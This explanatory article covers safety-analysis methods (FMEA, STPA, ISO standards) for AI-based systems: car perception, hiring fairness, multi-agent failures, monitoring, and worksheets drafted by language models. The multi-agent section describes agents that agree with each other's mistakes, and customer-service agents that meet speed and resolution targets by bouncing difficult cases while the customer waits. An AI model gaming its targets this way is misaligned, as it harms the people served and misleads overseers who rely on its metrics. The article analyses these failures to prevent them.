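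Car makers already have separate standards for the two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function is inadequate or people misuse it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that allows the driver to let go of the steering wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs the driver to steer.

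The engineers, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, first analysed unintended activation as a malfunction. The function got the lowest classification, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. When they analysed the same function under ISO 21448, they found a potentially serious hazard that needed further assessment. The first analysis relied on the driver as a safeguard, but the hazard begins when the car signals to the driver that it is safe to let go. Abbaspour and colleagues describe STPA as suitable for both kinds of hazard, but they used a tree of causes to trace this one.

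### Fairness as part of the analysis

A system can also meet its specification while treating some people much worse than others. Suppose the specification for a pedestrian detector allows it to miss at most 1.5 per cent of pedestrians, and it misses 1 per cent of adults and 4 per cent of children. If a tenth of pedestrians are children, its overall miss rate is 1.3 per cent, which meets the specification.

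Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, propose an FMEA that names the user groups affected by each failure mode. They define fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong the claims are, and use this definition to calculate how likely and how severe unfairness is. Children have at least as strong a claim as adults to a car that stops for them, so the detector would be unfair even though it meets its limit. The calculation helps only if people agree on the claims, and agreement is harder to reach for a loan or a job than for a car's brakes.

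In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues analysed a hiring process in which software extracts information from CVs, an AI model ranks the candidates and a recruiter chooses whom to interview. They adapted preliminary hazard analysis, a top-down method for early designs. Three of the researchers identified eight hazards and traced where each could spread. For example, the extraction software might treat maternity leave as missing experience, which would lower a candidate's rank and make the recruiter less likely to see her CV.

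Another hazard was that recruiters might interview only the candidates at the top of the list. A test of the ranking model alone would not reveal this, because the harm also depends on what recruiters do with the ranking. To counter such hazards, the researchers changed the process, for instance by adding a step to check the extracted information.

One of their ratings depended heavily on who decided what counts as a loss. The model gave higher scores to candidates from prestigious universities. The researchers rated the impact as "none" and proposed no change, because the employer wanted this preference. A candidate who couldn't afford such a university might rate it differently. The worksheet at least records the decision, so somebody can challenge it. Participants in two focus groups found the method useful, but nobody has yet tested it in a real hiring process.

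### Several agents in one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published guidance on groups of AI agents in July 2025. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider organisations that control all their own agents. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and describe six failure modes:

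- one agent's errors spread to others
- agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop
- agents based on similar models fail on the same inputs
- agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them
- an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do
- agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result together

The last two can happen without a mistake in any agent's own task. Reid and colleagues mention a personnel agent that handles new employees and has to coordinate with agents for computer access and pay. Suppose a new employee's start date moves back by a month. The personnel agent updates its record and assumes that the access agent reads it. The access agent works from the original request and opens the accounts on the old date. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the accounts stay open and unused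 for a month.

Sensible goals could produce poor results in customer service. An agent with a target for speed may pass on every difficult case, and the next agent, with a target for the share of cases it solves, may send them back. The agents could both meet their targets this way while the customer is kept waiting.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. They also distinguish a failure mode from a risk, which includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Their guidance covers failure modes and likelihood, but leaves severity and remedies to each organisation because both depend on what the agents are for. A company that uses the six failure modes as a checklist therefore still has to fill in the effects column itself.

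### Whether to start from failures

System theorists argue that listing component failures is the wrong way to begin. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, summarise the view of Nancy Leveson, who developed the accident model behind STPA, that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and making each part more reliable may not make the system safer. The garage case supports this argument, because a search tool that was better at matching text would have returned the old procedure even more consistently.

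Defenders of FMEA can reply that nothing restricts it to separate parts. Pan and colleagues extend it to interfaces, stored memory and the conduct of agents. For the maintenance assistant, a team could use the interfaces as the items on its worksheet:

| Interface | What should cross it | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to search index | notice of a withdrawal | missing or late | the assistant gives the old procedure |
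| Search tool to language model | the procedure, its version and whether it is in force | incomplete | the model presents an old version as current |
| Language model to technician | the steps, the version and the sensor they apply to | incomplete | the technician can't check the answer |
| Garage to office | the version used on each car | missing | nobody can find the affected cars |

Any of the first three rows could have led to a change that prevented the accident, and the team would have needed only a familiar worksheet and a few guide words.

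Some experimental evidence also supports examining interfaces. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested an early-stage AI system for financial audits in 220 runs, using artificial documents with planted errors. Their monitors could not distinguish the documents with errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together hid the difference. One monitor found the same integration fault in every run. The team also sorted the findings using severity levels adapted from FMEA, sending 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. They tested a single unfinished system with known integration faults, so the result does not show how common such faults are in finished products.

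The weakness of an interface FMEA is that it covers only the interfaces on its list. If an engineer copied the list from the software's block diagram, it would include only existing connections. The garage company has no connection between the office's register and the search index, so the first row of the table would be missing. A functional FMEA can avoid this omission if the team starts with the function "the technician gets the procedure now in force" and works out what information it requires. STPA depends less on the team writing the right function at the start, because looking for missing feedback is a normal part of the analysis.

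In the text-to-image trial, FMEA and STPA took the same analyst about the same time, so the claim that FMEA takes less effort also needs qualification. The interviews suggest that the extra effort of STPA lies mostly in training people and bringing several teams together. A company whose staff already know FMEA would save that effort by using it, but a company new to both methods might save much less.

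Language models may reduce the cost of STPA, which Tetteh and colleagues consider a bigger limit on its use than doubts about its value. For each control action, their software creates four empty slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe. A language model must describe an unsafe action in each slot or explain why the slot does not apply. The model therefore can't skip a slot, but it can still give a poor answer, and the software doesn't add control actions that are missing from the diagram.

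Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to this kind of software. They identified hazards such as sending out a report with unresolved validation errors and losing track of which model version produced a result, and derived eight safeguards from them. When the software analysed its own design, two strong models together produced text matching all eight safeguards, while a weaker pair matched only three. The scoring only matched words, so it shows that the strong models mentioned the right topics, not that their analysis was correct.

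A team with an existing FMEA could get much of the benefit of STPA by first drawing the control diagram, then giving every connection its own row in the FMEA, including connections the system needs but does not yet have.

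## Reviewing an analysis and keeping it current

The worksheet for emergency braking might have 300 rows once a team has added those for the detector's errors, the steps of its training and the connections between parts. Someone who did not write the rows then has to accept or reject the analysis. Reading every row as carefully as the team did would take too long, but a random sample can miss many faults. If a reviewer checks 30 rows and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10 per cent of all the rows could still be faulty. It is safer to read every row with a high severity rating and sample the rest.

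For each of those rows, the reviewer can ask five questions in this order:

| Question | Reason to send the row back |
|---|---|
| Is the item at a useful level? | the item is "the AI system", or a single layer of the network |
| Does a row for a model name its conditions? | one rating covers day, night and rain |
| Do the rates have intervals? | the row has a bare number, or counts images of the same person as independent |
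| Has the team looked for shared causes? | the detector and its safeguard use the same camera |
| Did somebody measure the effect of the action? | a rating improved without a new test |

The order saves time. If a row fails the first question, the others are pointless, because nobody can measure the rate of "wrong output".

### A poor row and its repair

In this illustrative example, the left-hand version looks complete, with no empty cells and an RPN of 40.

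| Column | Poor row | Repaired row |
|---|---|---|
| Item | AI perception | pedestrian detector 4.2, with its camera settings and score threshold |
| Failure mode | wrong output | does not mark a pedestrian in time for the car to stop |
| Condition | all | rainy night, lit city streets, up to 50 km/h |
| Effect | reduced performance, possible injury | car hits the pedestrian |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
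| Occurrence | 2 | 6 of 300 encounters (2%), upper bound 3.9% |
| Detection | 2, runtime monitor | monitor overlooks 10% of misses by day and night together; not measured in rain |
| Shared causes | none | water on the windscreen affects the detector and the monitor |
| Action | continue to improve the model | add rainy-night images and retrain; test the monitor in rain |
| Result | risk accepted | version 4.3 missed 2 of 600 encounters (0.3%), upper bound 1.0%; monitor test still open |

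Under Action Priority, the poor row's ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection give a Low priority, so no action is required. An occurrence rating of 6 or more would make the priority High, however good the monitor was. The main problem is therefore that the occurrence rating, which decided the outcome, was a guess. A reviewer can find this by asking where the rating came from.

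The shared cause matters nearly as much. If the monitor overlooks 10 per cent of the detector's misses, about 0.2 per cent of pedestrians on rainy nights go undetected by both. If water on the windscreen makes the monitor overlook half of the detector's misses, the figure is 1 per cent. The team had measured the monitor, but under the wrong conditions.

The reviewer should also ask whether the improvement could be luck. The two tests had eight misses in total, six of them in the smaller test. If retraining had changed nothing, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 50, so version 4.3 is probably better on rainy nights. This is stronger evidence than the lower ratings Kisling and colleagues gave their radiotherapy tool after adding checks, because those ratings were the team's own estimates.

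The reviewer still can't close the row because the monitor test is unfinished. The team's dry-day figures also come from version 4.2, and version 4.3 is a different model.

### Changes that make a rating out of date

A worksheet for a pressure sensor may stay accurate for years because the sensor stays the same, but one for an AI detector may become outdated sooner if the company retrains the detector every month. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) describe FMEA documents as static and hard to adapt to design changes, and report that companies often treat the analysis as a compliance exercise.

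A change seldom invalidates the whole worksheet. A missed pedestrian has the same effect after retraining as before, so the team can keep that column and repeat the measurements. A new tool for an agent is different, because it can create effects that were impossible before. These examples are illustrative:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| the developers retrain the detector | occurrence and detection ratings | the tests in every condition, including the monitor's |
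| the garage company rewrites the maintenance assistant's prompt | occurrence ratings | a fixed set of questions, mostly about revised procedures |
| the assistant gets a tool for ordering parts | failure modes, effects and severity | a what-if session, then new rows |
| trainees start using the assistant | detection ratings that relied on experienced technicians | a test with planted wrong steps |
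| the car goes on sale in a wetter country | overall miss rate | the weighting of the conditions |

Comparing overall miss rates is a weak way to check a retrained model because it can hide new failures. Suppose version 4.2 misses 12 pedestrians in 1,000 recorded encounters and version 4.3 misses 10 in the same recordings (illustrative figures). Version 4.3 may have found nine of the people the old version missed and missed seven the old version found. The team should look at those seven. If five of them were carrying umbrellas, the worksheet needs a new row, even though the overall rate improved.

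The last two changes in the table are easy to overlook because they happen without a software release. To catch them, a company can give each measured rate an expiry date and count each month how often the car meets each condition. For changes to the software, the release system could compare the version numbers in the worksheet with those in the car and block the release if they differ. A company that rents a model from a supplier needs a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of a change.

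### From field reports back to the worksheet

Reports from customers, garages and the cars themselves can show where the worksheet is wrong. For each report, someone looks for the matching row. If there is none, the team adds one. Otherwise, it compares the number of reports with the number it expected.

Suppose the team expects four reports of late braking a month. Seven in one month is no cause for alarm, because chance would produce seven or more about one month in nine. Chance would produce eleven or more only about once in 350 months, so the team should reopen the row if it sees that many. The expected number should be for reports rather than failures, because many failures go unreported, and a low count may only mean that drivers have stopped reporting them.

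Sorting the reports is a large job, and language models can help with it. In *AI-driven FMEA*, El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues started with about 227,000 customer reviews of cars and used software to select about 18,000 negative ones that mentioned a part. Three language models then extracted the failure modes from a random sample of 100, and 80 to 91 per cent of their answers substantially agreed with those of two experts, although a language model scored the agreement. One model found no failure in "No way can you fit 3 car seats in the back row", a complaint that a seat designer would want to know about.

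Automatic monitors can produce far more findings than customers do. The financial audit experiment by Boston and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a team sorts these findings by severity. Of the 220 runs, 100 had a planted error. Eight monitors looked for unusual results by comparing documents within a run, comparing runs with each other, and checking whether the system had processed every document it should have.

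Fixed rules sent people only the findings at the two most severe of four levels. Of those 243 findings, 220 came from one monitor that raised the same alarm in every run. The simulator had counted hidden computer files as documents, so the alarm reflected a problem with the test set-up rather than the audit system. That left only 23 findings from which an engineer could learn something about the system's own behaviour.

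The main fault was among the findings that people would not have seen. The system read every document as an invoice, which produced 10,057 findings, all rated "marginal". That rating was right for each finding on its own, but together with a second fault, which kept the system from comparing documents, the mistake left the system unable to report any of the planted errors. An FMEA team would have traced the mistake's effect on the whole audit and given it a much higher severity. Findings therefore need to be grouped by cause before anyone rates them, and these 10,057 belong in one row.

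The experiment covers only the first half of the loop, from finding an unusual result to getting it to a person. Boston and colleagues used no field data and did not feed the findings into a design worksheet. Their rules also used severity alone, because a test of a single system could not show how likely each failure would be in use. To complete the loop, a company would have to match each group of findings to a worksheet row, correct the rating, change the system and measure again.

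### Guidance in the standards

Standards bodies have begun to cover some of this. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in safety functions, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its chapter on methods has a section on process FMEA for offline training, meaning training that ends before the model goes into use. The ML FMEA provides a template for this kind of analysis. Another section covers monitoring and feedback from incidents. A technical report sets no requirements, so a reviewer can't reject a worksheet for departing from it.

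The report's introduction also explains why a model that keeps learning in use is a problem for safety engineers. Each update moves its behaviour further from what they tested, so the measured rates in a worksheet start to go out of date on the first day of use. A company that can't repeat the tests after every update has to stop the learning, or save up the changes and test them together before release.

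ISO and IEC are working on a longer series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions.

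Car makers have two more specific documents. ISO 21448, which Qualcomm's engineers used for the hands-off driving function, also applies when a detector that is working as built sometimes misses an object. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both inadequate outputs from AI in road vehicles and faults in the hardware that runs the model. A reviewer who receives only a worksheet of malfunctions for a car with a learned detector should therefore also ask for an analysis of the errors the detector can make when nothing has malfunctioned.

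The main change in 2026 concerns medical devices, whose makers manage risk under ISO 14971. In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply that standard to machine learning. It builds on 2023 guidance by AAMI, an American association for medical technology, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). ISO/TS 24971-2 adds no process or requirements to ISO 14971.

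SIST's final draft of *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* (2026) tells manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria for a model at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. This advice would help with any worksheet. If a team measures a miss rate of 2 per cent and then chooses a limit of 2.5 per cent, the test can't show that the model is unacceptable. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the dates of the limit and the test. The draft also covers collecting, reviewing and acting on information after a product goes on sale, and recognises that a model may need retraining after a period of use.

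The new document excludes devices that use language models or other generative AI. A hospital reviewing an analysis of a chatbot for patients can still use ISO 14971 itself, but not this guidance.

### Worksheets drafted by language models

Reviewers increasingly have to judge worksheets written with help from a language model. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, includes 29 papers on FMEA. Language models are attractive for this work because worksheets can be long and expensive to write. *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues) reports that an FMEA with more than 1,500 failure modes is not unusual and can cost millions of dollars in labour.

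A tool developed at IBM drafts worksheets using a library of more than 700 written by experts. In a test of the first step, listing the parts of a machine that can fail, the best model named only 18 per cent of the parts on the experts' list when it had no examples from the library. With 15 examples it named 61 per cent, and merging several answers raised this to 67 per cent. A worksheet based on that list would still omit all the failure modes of the missing third. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably find more parts.

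In a later paper, *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had language models read diagrams of car systems. The models were 92 per cent accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70 to 90 per cent accurate in the ratings. They could not reliably propose new ways to detect a failure, which is often what a designer most needs.

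Language models can also add to an existing list of failure modes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) revisits the Radiation Planning Assistant, for which two human teams had already published analyses. Team members used four models to produce 190 more failure modes. They removed 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that they considered new.

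The three failure modes with the highest risk were about responsibility: staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it, each person leaves a check to someone else, or nobody is assigned to check the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, though they had safeguards against them. It is debatable how new the top one was, because an earlier human analysis had listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count theirs as different because its cause is confusion about roles rather than too much trust in the software.

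The models' ratings were of little use. Their average RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, partly because the team kept the higher RPN when two models rated the same failure differently. The ranking of failure modes is better evidence. The models and the experts agreed on which of two failure modes was worse about 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The study does not show how much the models would have missed on their own, because it was designed to find additions to the existing lists.

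A larger test found the same weakness in ratings. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models cases from a set of 3,000 industrial hazard analyses, all about a car that produces driving force unintentionally. Car makers do this kind of analysis before an FMEA. Engineers rate severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the car, then derive a safety class from the three ratings. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but on a scale from 0 to 1, their best score was 0.20 for matching the experts' chain of events and 0.26 for the safety class.

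Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them miss more of the cases that needed special safety measures. The share they classed as needing none rose from 15 to 41 per cent. A reviewer should not take a careful explanation beside a low rating as evidence that the rating is right.

There is little evidence about time saved. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60 to 80 per cent in certification effort. Nair and colleagues did not time their study, and their team had to read 190 entries to obtain 79.

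Siddique's main concern is what a draft does to the people who check it. They tend to look for failures of the kind already listed, spend most of their time verifying entries, doubt their own additions, and get less time because the draft appeared so quickly. Siddique illustrates the result with a person who would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone and a model that finds 65 per cent. If the person starts from the draft and, for these four reasons, keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what is missing, the two together find

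0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

of the hazards, which is fewer than the person would have found alone. If the person makes a list first and the model then suggests additions, Siddique's estimate is 90 per cent.

Siddique chose these numbers rather than measuring them. The conclusion depends less on their exact values than this suggests, because in this example the draft does harm unless the reviewer keeps about two-thirds of their ability. It is unknown whether real reviewers keep that much. Siddique cites one relevant experiment with 758 consultants, in which those using AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities, but the task was not safety engineering.

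A worksheet that people wrote can look identical to one that a model drafted and people only approved. The reviewer therefore has to ask who made the first list, which rows came from a model, and how well that model had done on a similar system. A dated list that people wrote before they saw the model's draft is good evidence of independent work.

A company can also test its reviewers, as the researchers did with the physicists who checked radiotherapy plans. Before the review, somebody removes ten known failure modes from the draft, including a few severe ones, and afterwards counts how many the reviewers put back. If they restore only four, their approval of the remaining rows is weak evidence that nothing else is missing.
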